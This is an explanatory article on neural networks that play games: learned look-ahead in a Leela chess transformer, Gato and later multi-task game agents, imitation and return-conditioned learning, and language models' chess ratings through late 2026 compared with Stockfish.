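Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that one of Leela's transformers represents future moves internally even though it never generates a future position. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one of these, White gives up a knight on g6 so that, after a pawn captures it, a rook can deliver checkmate on h4.

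Because each square is a token, researchers can look for where the network stores information about a move. Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that altered the network's choice of move. They then copied the internal numbers for one square from the altered position into the network's processing of the original one. Doing this in a middle layer for the square where the third move would land (h4 in the example) reduced the probability of the correct first move, on average by enough to take 50% down to 13%. Among squares not directly involved in the first move, the third move or the alteration, copying the most influential one would on average take 50% down only to about 37%.

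They also found that one component in a late layer carries this information from the third move's square back to the first's. Setting one number in that component to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, would cut a 50% probability to 18% or less in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple classifier they trained to read the third move's destination from the network's internal state was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

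This is evidence that the network looks ahead along one line in difficult positions. Jenner and colleagues avoid calling it search, which would involve comparing several lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found similar effects for the fifth move and weaker ones for the seventh. The paper also gives some evidence that the network compares lines. In a set of 609 puzzles chosen to test alternatives, disrupting the squares of one line often made the network switch to the other.

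"Searchless" therefore accurately describes the program around the network, but not necessarily what the network itself computes. Look-ahead inside the network still differs from search because the network has a fixed number of layers and does the same amount of work on every position, whereas a search can keep going when a position is difficult. A search program also applies the exact rules at each step, while a network relies on a learned approximation. These limits are consistent with the decline in Chessformer's results as checkmates get longer.

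A network may find the right move in an earlier layer but not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the same Leela network's top-ranked move after each layer. Playing strength stays near 1,000 points through the middle layers, reaches 1,670 one layer before the end and jumps to 2,268 at the output. But in 8,648 difficult puzzles, an earlier layer ranked the winning move first and the output did not. Most of these moves were sacrifices, and the last layers favoured safer moves. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted a late layer to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

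In 97% of these puzzles, the network's own value output was higher after the winning move than after the move the network chose, so a program that compared the two values would have solved them. This probably helps explain why Leela and Chessformer play better with one evaluation per legal move than with one per position. Strictly speaking, evaluating the position after each legal move is already a one-move search.

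### What these networks rule out

General language models are also transformers, and many of them play chess badly, possibly because the architecture is unsuited to the game. Chessformer is only weak evidence against this explanation because its designers modified the transformer for chess. MAV is better evidence, and the most direct test is in *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (Junkin and Nathanson, 2025), which starts with an ordinary language model.

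Researchers fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-weight version of Llama, Meta's openly available language model, on the positions that Ruoss and colleagues had labelled. The prompt contains a description of the board, a list of the legal moves and an instruction in English to choose the best one. Before this training, the model chose Stockfish's top move in about 0.6% of some 12,800 test positions, worse than picking a legal move at random. Afterwards it did so in 58%. Its rating was about 2630, based on 1,000 games against each of 11 reduced-strength settings of Stockfish. That rating is on yet another scale and comes from a single training run.

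Llama reads text in one direction, so when it processes a square, it can use only the squares listed before it. This restriction weakened its play only slightly, since a network without it reached about 2680. A third network, which had to work out the position from the list of moves played so far, reached only about 2000. Junkin and Nathanson attribute this to the extra work of reconstructing the board, but that network also trained on different games and played only White, which could also have lowered its score.

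Architecture alone therefore can't explain why general models play weakly. Llama's design stayed the same, and its play improved because it was trained on a very large number of positions labelled with good moves. The way a model receives the position may also matter. None of these experiments tested whether a network can play this well and keep the other abilities of a language model. Schultz and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to this, but MAV cannot hold a conversation, and Junkin and Nathanson report only how their model plays chess.

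## One network trained on many tasks: Gato and its successors

The chess experiments with MAV and Llama left open whether one network can play well and keep unrelated abilities. In 2022, Reed and colleagues at DeepMind tested a broader version of that question by training Gato on 604 tasks. They trained it almost entirely by imitation, so its results depend heavily on the specialists it copied.

### How Gato turns everything into tokens

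Gato is a transformer, so every kind of data first has to become tokens:

- Text becomes a series of word pieces from a vocabulary of 32,000, numbered from 0.
- Button presses and other discrete values become whole numbers from 0 to 1,023.
- Joint angles, torques (turning forces) and other continuous values are compressed into the range from −1 to 1, which is divided into 1,024 equal bins numbered from 32,000. A compressed value of 0.5 falls in bin 768 and becomes token 32,768.
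- An image becomes a row of patches, each 16 pixels square. A small image network converts each patch into a list of numbers of the same length as the one the model looks up for any other token.

In a game or a robot task, each moment contributes the tokens for the observation, then a separator, then the tokens for the action. A recorded episode becomes one long sequence, and Gato learns to predict the next token, as a language model does. The training loss covers only part of the sequence:

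L = −Σ m_l · log p(s_l | s_1, …, s_{l−1})

Here s_l is the token at position l. The mask m_l is 1 for text and actions and 0 for images and other observations. Gato is therefore trained to predict the expert's actions but not the next screen. To act, the program feeds the current observation to the network, which generates the action tokens one by one. The program then carries out the action and adds the next observation to the sequence.

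Different tasks can present Gato with the same observations. A robot arm above three coloured blocks might have to stack red on blue or blue on green, and Gato receives no task label. A quarter of the training sequences therefore began with a prompt taken from another episode by the same agent on the same task. Half of these prompts came from the end of the episode and so tended to show the goal. After training, an operator selects a task by placing the start of a successful demonstration before the first observation. This method selects among tasks Gato has already learned; in early trials on new tasks, prompts brought no significant improvement. Prompt length is also limited, because the network can process only 1,024 tokens at a time and one camera image can take up more than a hundred.

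Gato has 1.2 billion weights, whereas PaLM, a Google language model from the same year, has 540 billion. Reed and colleagues kept Gato small so that it could control a real robot arm. The arm needs 20 commands a second, and each command consists of five numbers that Gato generates one at a time, which leaves about 10 milliseconds per number.

### How well Gato performed

Reed and colleagues scored each simulated task on a scale from 0 for random actions to 100% for the expert that supplied the training data. They report that Gato passed 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. The count needs some care. The 604 seem to include eight text and image datasets, which have no expert score, and 254 of the remaining 596 tasks come from one 3D environment, DeepMind Lab. Results for the other groups show how close Gato came to its teachers:

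| Group of tasks | Number | Gato's results |
|---|---|---|
| BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world) | 46 | Above 80% of expert score on all but three |
| Meta-World (simulated robot arm) | 45 | Above 50% on 44, above 80% on 35, above 90% on 3 |
| DeepMind Control Suite (simulated bodies) | 30 | Above 50% on 21, above 80% on 18 |
| Atari | 51 | Average human score or better on 23, over twice the human score on 11 |

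Gato was usually competent but seldom matched the expert. On the hardest BabyAI level it scored 75%, while two published systems trained on that level alone scored 77% and 90%.

On the real robot, the task was to stack a red block on a blue one within 20 seconds. Gato made 200 attempts with each of five sets of shapes that were not in its training data. It succeeded in 24.5% of attempts with the first set, 50.5% with the third and 66.5% with the fifth. BC-IMP, a specialist trained by imitation on stacking alone, succeeded in 23%, 39.3% and 66% of attempts with the same sets. Training on other tasks did not visibly hurt Gato's stacking, although neither system was reliable.

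On Atari, by contrast, the Atari-only network beat the average human on 44 games, while Gato, which was the same size, did so on 23. The specialist fell short only on the seven games where the agents that produced the training data were also below human level. Reed and colleagues suggest that a larger Gato might close the gap. The experiment can't confirm this, because the two networks differed in their share of Atari data as well as in the number of skills they had to learn. Less than a tenth of Gato's training sequences came from these 51 games, while the specialist trained on nothing else.

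A second specialist shows that size isn't always the obstacle. This network has only 79 million weights and was trained on all 50 Meta-World tasks, where it succeeded in 96.6% of its attempts. Gato is fifteen times larger but exceeded 90% of the expert's score on only three Meta-World tasks. The two measures aren't identical, but the contrast is large.

### Why imitation tends towards the teacher's level

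Most of Gato's control data came from specialist agents, each trained by reinforcement learning in its own environment. A network that predicted an expert's actions perfectly would match the expert's score. Errors usually lower the score and can lead to situations that are missing from the expert's recordings. An imitator can still score higher than the average of its demonstrations.

Suppose a game consists of a single decision. In the recordings, 60% of players made a choice worth 10 points, 30% made one worth 50 and 10% made one worth 100. Their average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.1 × 100 = 31 points. A perfect imitator makes the same choices in the same proportions, so it also averages 31. If the developers first discard every game below 80 points, only the best choice is left to copy, and the imitator averages 100. Gato's developers filtered this way, keeping episodes that reached at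 least 80% of the expert's best sustained score.

Conditioning on the score has the same effect without discarding any recordings. Each recording includes its final score as an extra token, so the network learns which choices go with which scores. During play, the program enters a high score and the network produces a matching choice. In a longer game, the network may even beat the best recording by playing the first level as one player did and the second as another did. But neither technique is likely to find a 200-point choice that no recorded player made.

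Both techniques can fail when scores depend on luck. Suppose half the players took a safe 50 points, and the other half took a gamble that pays 100 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The average score across all players is 30. Filtering at 80 points keeps only the winning gambles, so the imitator always gambles and averages 10.

Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, applied conditioning to Atari. They trained one network with 200 million weights on recordings from 41 games. The recordings came from single-game agents at every stage of learning, from beginner to expert. At each moment the network first predicts the return, the total reward still to come, and then an action to go with it. To get expert play, the program shifts the predicted probabilities towards high returns:

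log P(R | expert) = log P(R) + κ(R − R_low)/(R_high − R_low) + constant

R is the return, which runs from R_low = −20 to R_high = 100, and κ is 10. A return of 60 is therefore weighted e⁴, or about 55, times as heavily as a return of 12. If the network had given 12 a probability of 50% and 60 a probability of 5%, 60 would now be more than five times as likely as 12. A return of 100 that started at one in a million would remain negligible, so the program targets scores that are high but plausible from the current position.

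The recordings had an average human-normalised score of 101%, and the network reached 126%. Both figures are interquartile means, which average only the middle half of the games. A version that simply imitated the recordings, without return tokens, did worse in 31 of the 41 games. Using smaller networks, Lee and colleagues also found that plain imitation improved when they kept only the best tenth of the recordings. A network conditioned on returns did better still when trained on all of them, perhaps because bad play also contains information about the game.

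Agents trained on a single game remained ahead of every multi-game network in the comparison. The multi-game networks were also uneven, as these average scores show:

| Game | Conditioned network | Plain imitation | One network learning from its own play in all games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 291 | 186 | 33 |
| Asterix | 14,706 | 5,163 | 2,949 |
| Bank Heist | 5 | 63 | 1,070 |
| Video Pinball | 1,008 | 1,141 | 85,351 |

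MuZero, trained on Breakout alone, scored 864. The conditioned network scored almost nothing in Bank Heist, so its higher aggregate score doesn't mean it could play every game in its training set.

Another way to outperform the teacher is to apply Q-learning to the recordings instead of copying the actions in them. Lee and colleagues found that their version of Q-learning didn't improve with network size, which they attributed to unstable training. *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* (2022) reports that performance does improve with size. Its single network beat the human score in 16 of 40 Atari games. Even when the recordings were nearly optimal, it outperformed imitation networks of 200 million weights with only half as many weights. The earlier failure was therefore probably due to the particular training set-up.

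### Interference and transfer

Training a network on additional tasks can change how well it performs the original one. Suppose a network scores 70 on task A when trained only on A, and 80 when trained on both A and B with the same amount of data for A. The gain of 10 is positive transfer. If the score had instead fallen to 60, the loss would be interference, also called negative transfer. Interference occurs because the tasks share weights, so an adjustment that improves performance on one task can worsen it on another.

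Reed and colleagues tested transfer with a smaller Gato of 364 million weights. They varied what it had learned before they fine-tuned it on the four held-out tasks:

- For swinging up a pole on a cart and for assembling parts with a simulated arm, earlier training on all the data helped most, and training on the same family of tasks came second. Text and images alone made no difference to the pole and made assembly worse.
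- For collecting apples in a 3D maze, experience of similar mazes was almost enough for the maximum score. Text and images also helped, possibly because the maze looks fairly natural.
- For the Atari game Boxing, a network with no earlier training did best.

Lee and colleagues obtained better transfer on Atari. They fine-tuned networks on five new games, with a hundredth of the data available for each training game. Every network pretrained on the other 41 games beat a Q-learning network trained from scratch. Boxing may be an unusual case, or Gato may have had too few demonstrations to adapt what it had learned elsewhere.

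*RoboCat* (Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest measurement of positive transfer in this line of work. It uses Gato's design for robot manipulation only, which makes RoboCat a broad specialist. The network has 1.18 billion weights and trained on 240 variations of tasks such as lifting, stacking and inserting objects, with a picture of the desired result in place of Gato's prompt. On a subset of these tasks, it did better than a network of the same size trained only on that subset. The extra tasks included real stacking and lifting, so the result shows the benefit of related experience more than of variety in general.

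On five sets of blocks that all three systems had trained with, RoboCat, Gato and the stacking specialist BC-IMP had almost the same average success rate:

| System | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Set 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCat | 87% | 70% | 82% | 93% | 68% | 80% |
| BC-IMP | 75% | 61% | 74% | 95% | 88% | 79% |
| Gato | 58% | 59% | 81% | 96% | 96% | 78% |

RoboCat and Gato had similar averages, but RoboCat scored 29 points higher on the first set and 28 points lower on the fifth. The similar averages therefore don't mean that the systems had learned the same skill.

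Transfer also depends on capacity. A RoboCat with 364 million weights stacked blocks about as well as the full version. At building towers, it did worse than networks trained only on that task, while the full version did better than them. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, likewise found that performance rose with model and data size. They trained one network of 317 million weights on 80 simulated control tasks with different bodies and sets of actions. TD-MPC2 is also a general method, since they used it with fixed settings to learn 104 tasks separately.

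A shared network also needs a balance between its tasks. Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues (2024), in *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent*, describe JAT, an open system modelled on Gato and less than a sixth of its size. They note that earlier research had found both positive and negative transfer between tasks, and they set the balance by hand. For example, they weighted errors on Meta-World tasks 50 times as heavily as the default because those tasks need precise movements. They call this choice heuristic and expect a systematic method to work better. JAT also learns to predict the next observation, which Gato's training masked out, and this improved its play. RoboCat's developers likewise found that predicting images helped.

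*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment, with 120 combinations of data volume, variety of games and model size. Early in training, the networks learned to use the controls, which helped in a wide range of games. Later gains came from knowledge of particular game worlds, which carried over only to similar ones. More variety in the training games also helped mainly with related games. This fits the earlier results, in which related robot tasks helped one another and pretraining did not help with Boxing.

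### Game agents in 2025 and 2026

Recent game agents learn from many more games than Gato did, and several start from a model already trained on text and images. They also tend to use the same controls as a human player. *Game-TARS* (2025) represents the actions in every game as mouse movements, clicks and key presses, so developers don't have to define a new set of actions for each game, and recordings from all games can train the same outputs.

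DeepMind's SIMA 2, described in *SIMA 2* (2025), is a small Gemini model trained further on ten 3D environments, seven of them commercial games. It receives the screen image and a written instruction, and writes keyboard and mouse commands as text. DeepMind first trained it on game data that came mostly from people, then used reinforcement learning on tasks whose completion a program could check. SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1, though it remained weak at combat. Its success rate was close to that of experienced players under the same time limits, some as short as three seconds, but people did better without the limits.

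In Minecraft and ASKA, two games absent from its training, SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than ten percentage points. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed 26 of 50 kinds of task at least once. People trying similar tasks for the first time succeeded about 19% of the time in Minecraft and 32% in ASKA. These human rates are a low standard for comparison, since the players had never seen the games and learned them within two or three tasks.

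SIMA 2 also provides a measurement of what a general model loses when it learns to play. The table gives the change in its scores relative to the original Gemini model:

| Test | After imitation | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| AIME (mathematics) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

The SIMA team calls these losses minor, which is fair for programming but not for mathematics and science. Scores there fell by 15 to 20%, even though the team mixed ordinary Gemini training data with the game recordings to prevent such losses. Without game training, the same small Gemini model completed only 3.2% of the tasks in the ten environments, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%, so the models had learned very little about controlling a character from general training alone.

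SIMA 2 can also improve without human demonstrations. In the game ASKA, a Gemini model scored recordings of SIMA 2's attempts, and SIMA 2 then trained on those scored attempts. Over several rounds, it passed the threshold for success on a fixed set of tasks and sometimes scored higher than recordings of human play. In a fuller version, Gemini also proposes the tasks.

Other developers have looked for more recordings. Gameplay videos are plentiful, but they rarely record which buttons the player pressed. *D2E* (2025) presents a network that infers key presses and mouse movements from video. On Battlefield 6, a shooter it hadn't trained on, it identified 63% of key presses correctly, which matched or slightly beat a single-game version. *NitroGen* (2026) extracted actions automatically from 40,000 hours of public video covering more than 1,000 games, then trained a network to imitate them.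 On unseen games, its success rate was up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than that of a network trained from scratch, though a relative gain can be large when the starting rate is low.

The newest agents combine imitation with learning from their own play. Luo and colleagues give results for three of them:

| Agent | Training | Test | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player-1 | 6,044 recorded episodes, then reinforcement learning in 16 synthetic environments | MineDojo-300, a set of Minecraft tasks | 12.6% for the best other agent tested | 38.3% |
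| Game2Player | 307 hours of play by AI agents in 568 adapted web games | GameWorld, an independent set of games | 30.0% before this training | 53.1% |
| Gamer | About 3,400 hours of gameplay, then reinforcement learning | Two unseen quests in a game it had trained on | 34.4% and 47.9% before later training stages | 80.0% and 83.6% |

*Player-1* (2026) attributes its gains outside the training environments to choosing those environments for the control skills they share. Gamer's result is narrower because it was tested on new quests in a game it had already trained on. All three comparisons are with other general agents or an earlier stage of the same agent, so they don't show how the agent would perform against a specialist trained at length on the test game.

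The need to act quickly still limits the size of these agents, as it limited Gato's. Luo and colleagues report a test on four sets of games, which either paused while the model computed its next action or kept running. With pauses, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 52 points and an early version of Gamer with 8 billion weights averaged about 34. Without pauses, GPT-5.6 Sol fell to 17.6 and Gamer only to 29.5.

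One response is to train a small network to act, with a larger one as its teacher. In *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026), a model with 27 billion weights played browser games to produce 31,626 examples for a model with 2 billion to imitate. The developers kept unsuccessful play in the examples. They then trained the small model by reinforcement learning on games from a collection of 395, so it could also learn from its own scores.

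### The dispute over scale

Gato set off a public argument about how far this approach could go. Nando de Freitas, who oversaw the project at DeepMind, disagreed with a sceptical opinion article in May 2022 and wrote, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" The Decoder's *General AI through scaling* reports that he included safety, efficiency, speed and better memory as well as size. In a second message, quoted in The Next Web's *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI*, he wrote that solving these scaling problems would deliver artificial general intelligence (AGI). He added that "philosophy about symbols" wasn't needed, because large networks could create and manipulate symbols themselves.

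The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus named this position "Scaling-Uber-Alles". He conceded that the name was a little unfair, because de Freitas knew that bigger models alone wouldn't be enough. His main objection was that impressive systems still made elementary mistakes. DALL-E 2, an image generator, could draw an astronaut on a horse but had trouble drawing a red cube on top of a blue one. In a later post, Marcus argued that years of improvement on some measures don't guarantee further improvement, and complained that de Freitas had never replied. In Fortune (2025), he still considered the scaling hypothesis unlikely to succeed, after about half a trillion dollars had been invested.

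According to *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a LessWrong post, Marcus published a list of problems GPT-2 couldn't solve, and GPT-3 solved most of them. He then listed 15 that GPT-3 couldn't solve, and GPT-4 solved most of those. A list of current failures is therefore weak evidence of a permanent limit. Some other limit may still exist, but to show that, Marcus would need an argument that doesn't depend on mistakes the next model may stop making.

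Gato's successors support part of de Freitas's claim. Performance rose with size in Gato, Multi-Game Decision Transformers and TD-MPC2. But Gemini Pro's 7% shows that a large model trained on text and images didn't learn game control as a by-product, and the later agents needed new data and reinforcement learning as well as larger networks. This counts against his claim if "scale" means only larger networks and more computing power. If it also includes new kinds of data and new training methods, the agents' progress is consistent with the claim, as almost any advance made with neural networks would be.

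## General language models at chess, Go and poker

Gemini Pro completed only 7% of the tasks in SIMA 2's game worlds, probably because text and images rarely record how a player controls a character. Chess is a better test of general training, since millions of games are available as text, along with books and commentary. The best language models now play chess like strong amateurs, but others much newer than GPT-3.5 still play worse than one version of it did in 2023.

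### Chess from 2023 to early 2026

OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct in September 2023. Unlike a chatbot, it continues whatever text it receives. The researcher Nicholas Carlini gave it the moves of a game in ordinary notation (such as 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3) and played whatever move it wrote next. The model played at about club level. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) says that closer analysis traced this skill to memorised patterns, not reasoning. The patterns must be fairly flexible, though, because most games soon reach positions that nobody has recorded.

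In August 2025 Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science contests, opened Game Arena, where general models play against one another. Its first event was a chess knockout between eight models, in matches of up to four games, according to Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*. The models received text input and had no tools. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 in the final, and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat o4-mini 3.5–0.5 for third place, as Chess.com reported in *OpenAI's o3 Crushes Grok 4 In Final, Wins Kaggle's AI Chess Exhibition*.

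The quality of play was low. In The Spectator's *LLM chess*, Luke McShane (2025) describes a game from the final that began with ten reasonable moves of the Sicilian Defence. Then o3 left its queen where a bishop could take it. Four moves later, Grok 4 captured a pawn with its queen, which allowed a knight to attack the queen and king at once. McShane suggests that the models repeat openings from their training text and go wrong later. However, most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves, which he considers a large improvement on earlier models.

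A short knockout can't rank eight players reliably, so Google based the official ranking on a separate contest in which every model played every other model. Chessdom reported more than 40 games per pairing.

The LLM CHESS benchmark, published in December 2025, tested a much wider range of models. Kolasani and colleagues had each model play 30 games as Black against an opponent that chose moves at random. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer, won 45% of these games on average, compared with 0.7% for other models. The models without reasoning training lost 72% of their games because they failed to give a valid instruction to the software running the game, and only 3% by checkmate. Many of the poor results therefore reflect trouble following the procedure more than weakness at chess.

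Only a few models did well enough to face Dragon, a chess engine with adjustable strength. The strongest, o3, had a rating of 758, only slightly above the chess.com average.

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a later Kaggle contest among models available in February 2026. Each pair of models played 40 games. Models received the position and all previous moves, but no list of legal moves. A model that failed four times in a row to give a legal move lost the game. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash finished about 300 points ahead of o3. o3 did at least as well as GPT-5.2, which is eight months newer.

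The models nearly always chose the Sicilian Defence, so the Game Arena team repeated the contest from 20 other popular openings. The ranking hardly changed, which shows that the leaders don't depend on the Sicilian. But each opening consisted of only one move by each side, so the leaders could still have relied on memorised openings.

### The ladder in November 2026

The most current ratings come from a public ladder that one developer runs. Models play one another and a few programs with known ratings on Lichess. Three of these programs are a random mover, a conventional engine called Eubos, and Maia, a family of networks that imitate human players of a given strength. The developer fixes the programs' ratings, which ties the ladder to the Lichess scale for slow games. Each model receives the position in two forms, the moves so far and its own earlier reasoning. These were some of the ratings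 in mid-November 2026:

| Model and reasoning effort | Released | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Legal at first attempt | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | Nov 2026 | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 | 99.8% | $0.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | Feb 2026 | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 | 99.7% | $3.95 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | Sep 2026 | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 | 99.5% | at least $1.58 |
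| Claude Fable 5.2, high | Nov 2026 | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 | 98.2% | about $2.09 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | Sep 2023 | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 | 99.6% | $0.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | Jul 2026 | 1587 | 1416–1758 | 23 | 98.7% | at least $1.20 |
| GPT-5.4, high | Mar 2026 | 1148 | 956–1339 | 30 | 99.7% | at least $0.91 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | Apr 2026 | 501 | 359–643 | 55 | 96.8% | at least $4.20 |
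| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 6 | −82 to 95 | 204 | 86.9% | $0.15 |

The developer estimates that Gemini 4 Carbon's rating corresponds to about 2130 on the FIDE scale, just below the 2200 that the lowest master title requires. Its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro rests on only 13 games and could easily be luck. The developer also expects language models to do worse against people than these ratings suggest, because people are better at finding and exploiting a consistent weakness.

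Small differences in the legal-move rate matter because a second illegal move loses the game, as under FIDE rules. If a model makes 40 moves in a game and its errors are independent, a legal-move rate of 99.8% gives it about a 0.3% chance of making two illegal moves. The chance rises to 16% at a rate of 98.2%, and to 37% at GPT-5.5's 96.8%. GPT-4, at 86.9%, would almost always lose this way unless its opponent made two illegal moves first. A model can therefore be rated far below the random mover, which has a rating of 400 and never makes an illegal move.

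These results supersede the main finding of *ChessArena*. In over 800 games, Liu and colleagues found no language model that could beat Maia-1100, which plays like an average amateur. The best model they tested, o3, was 272 rating points behind it, which implies an expected score of 17%. On the November ladder, 20 language-model entries rank above Maia-1100, though o3 still ranks below it. Some of these entries are the same model at different levels of effort, and several have played only a few games.

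### Why strong models can be weak at chess

GPT-5.5 came out more than two and a half years after GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct and is much more capable in general, but it is over 1,100 points weaker on the ladder and costs more than a hundred times as much per game. Evidently, skill at other things doesn't automatically bring skill at chess. There are four main explanations for this, and each has some evidence behind it.

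Training data is the most obvious factor. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, started near the bottom of the *ChessArena* ranking with a rating of 1335. Liu's team trained it on chess discussions and on games from their own contest, then used reinforcement learning with Stockfish judging its moves. Its rating rose to 1776, close to those of much larger reasoning models. Its scores on some programming, mathematics and logic tests also improved, and its other scores stayed about the same. A network can therefore learn some chess and keep its general abilities, though this one was still far below the best searchless chess networks. It also depended heavily on the harness, choosing one of Stockfish's three best moves 40% of the time when given a list of legal moves and 20% without one.

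Nobody outside the companies knows how much chess was in the leading models' training data. Google may have included more of it than OpenAI did for GPT-5.5, which would explain a good deal, but this is a guess.

Good results after chess training can also be misleading about what a model has learned. Tang (2026) tested this in *Generalization or Memorization?* by training KinGPT, a network of 25 million weights, only on chess positions paired with the best move. A version trained on 13 million puzzle positions solved 72% of 300 new puzzles with a checkmate in one to three moves. ChessGPT, a language model of 3 billion weights trained on chess games and writing, solved 16%. Another version of KinGPT, trained on 55,000 positions from games Stockfish played against weakened copies of itself, solved 2% and usually failed even to make a legal move.

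Tang concludes that pattern-matching largely explains the success of chess-trained language models on such tests. The experiment shows that a high puzzle score requires no general understanding of chess. But Tang kept the test positions out of the training data, so KinGPT must have learned patterns that carry over to new puzzles rather than just memorising positions. The second version's failure is hard to interpret because it had far fewer positions to learn from, as well as a different kind. The language models tested were also small, so the result may not apply to Gemini 4 or GPT-6.

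The second explanation is notation. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct did well when Carlini showed it a game in the format most published games use. The chat version of GPT-3.5 is rated −500 on the ladder, over 2,100 points lower. Training for conversation may have damaged its chess, or a conversation may be too unlike a game record for the model to show its skill. Many tests also ask for moves as pairs of squares, such as g1f3 for the knight move usually written Nf3. Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025) prefer this form in *ChessQA* because it is unambiguous, but a model that learned from ordinary game records has to translate its moves into it.

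A small change in a prompt's wording can have a large and unpredictable effect. When Tang added a line stating how many moves it would take to force checkmate, the share of legal moves rose from 5.5% to 20% for one small language model and fell from 19% to 3% for another of the same size. Larger models are probably less sensitive to wording, but Kolasani's team also found that results varied widely with the format of the prompt.

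The third explanation is that models lose track of the board. In one of the *ChessArena* tests, models had to work out the position from a long conversation containing all the moves. The table shows how often they then produced a legal move, compared with a test that gave them the current position:

| Model | Position given | Moves only |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.0% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5% | 68.7% |
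| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.5% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.6% | 72.7% |

The reasoning models tried to reconstruct the board and failed more often in longer games. GPT-4.1 did equally well in short and long games, but Liu's team found that it mostly guessed a plausible reply to the last move. In Game Arena, the weaker models needed more than five retries per game, and often more than ten. Typically only 10 to 20% of these retries came in the first half of the game. A common mistake was leaving the king in check.

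A model can read the board accurately and still play badly. Liu's team asked models to name the piece on a given square and list its legal moves. About 98% of the moves that Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 listed were correct, but Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only 14% of a set of puzzles, compared with 56% for o3 and 75% for Maia-1100. On the November ladder, GPT-5.4 makes as few illegal moves as Gemini 3.1 Pro but has a rating about 1,000 points lower. *ChessQA* separates these skills into 50 kinds of question, from updating a board after up to 15 moves to judging which side has the better position. Wen and colleagues found weaknesses at every level.

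Reasoning effort, the last explanation, makes an enormous difference to some models, but more of it doesn't always help:

| Model | Lower effort | Higher effort |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 623 (medium) | 1963 (high) |
| GPT-5.1 | 487 (no reasoning) | 1430 (high) |
| GPT-5.2 | 645 (no reasoning) | 1072 (high) |
| GPT-5.5 | 523 (low) | 501 (extra high) |

Extra effort raised Gemini 3 Pro's cost from $0.26 to $2.19 per game. The model presumably used the additional text to check moves and replies, which is a form of search. GPT-5.5 has a rating of only 103 with no reasoning, so a little effort did help it, but extra high effort cost eight times as much as low effort and brought no further gain. Longer reasoning only helps if the individual steps are reliable, and a model that misjudges positions or loses track of a piece can reason its way to a bad move. Effort therefore seems to help more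 when training has given a model more chess ability, but no experiment has varied effort and training in the same large model.

### The size of the gap to Stockfish

A direct comparison of ratings requires an assumption that is certainly not quite true, namely that the ladder and an engine list use the same scale. The CEGT list gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 3612 on one processor core. If the two scales matched, Gemini 4 Carbon would be 3612 − 2243 = 1,369 points behind, and its expected score would be

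E = 1/(1 + 10^(1369/400)) ≈ 0.0004

That is one draw in about 1,300 games. The ends of Gemini's interval give one draw in about 400 games and one in about 4,300. If the engine list's ratings are 300 points too high relative to Lichess, the estimate becomes one in about 240.

The time-limited Stockfish that labelled the data for Ruoss's searchless network gives a cautious lower limit on the gap between language models and specialist engines. It was rated 2711, 468 points above Gemini 4 Carbon, which would score about 6% against it. This comparison is also approximate, because the Stockfish rating is tied to Lichess blitz and the ladder's ratings are for slow games. Full-strength Stockfish is much stronger and would beat an unaided language model in practically every game. A language model with a chess network inside it can do far better. Princeton's Queen falls from 2697 to 514 when its engine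 network is removed, according to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026).

The gap has shrunk quickly since 2025, but the rate depends on where the measurement starts:

| Starting model | Gain up to Gemini 4 Carbon | Points per year | Years to close 1,369 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | 909 in 19 months | 574 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 280 in 12 months | 280 | 4.9 |
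| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 65 in 9 months | 87 | 16 |

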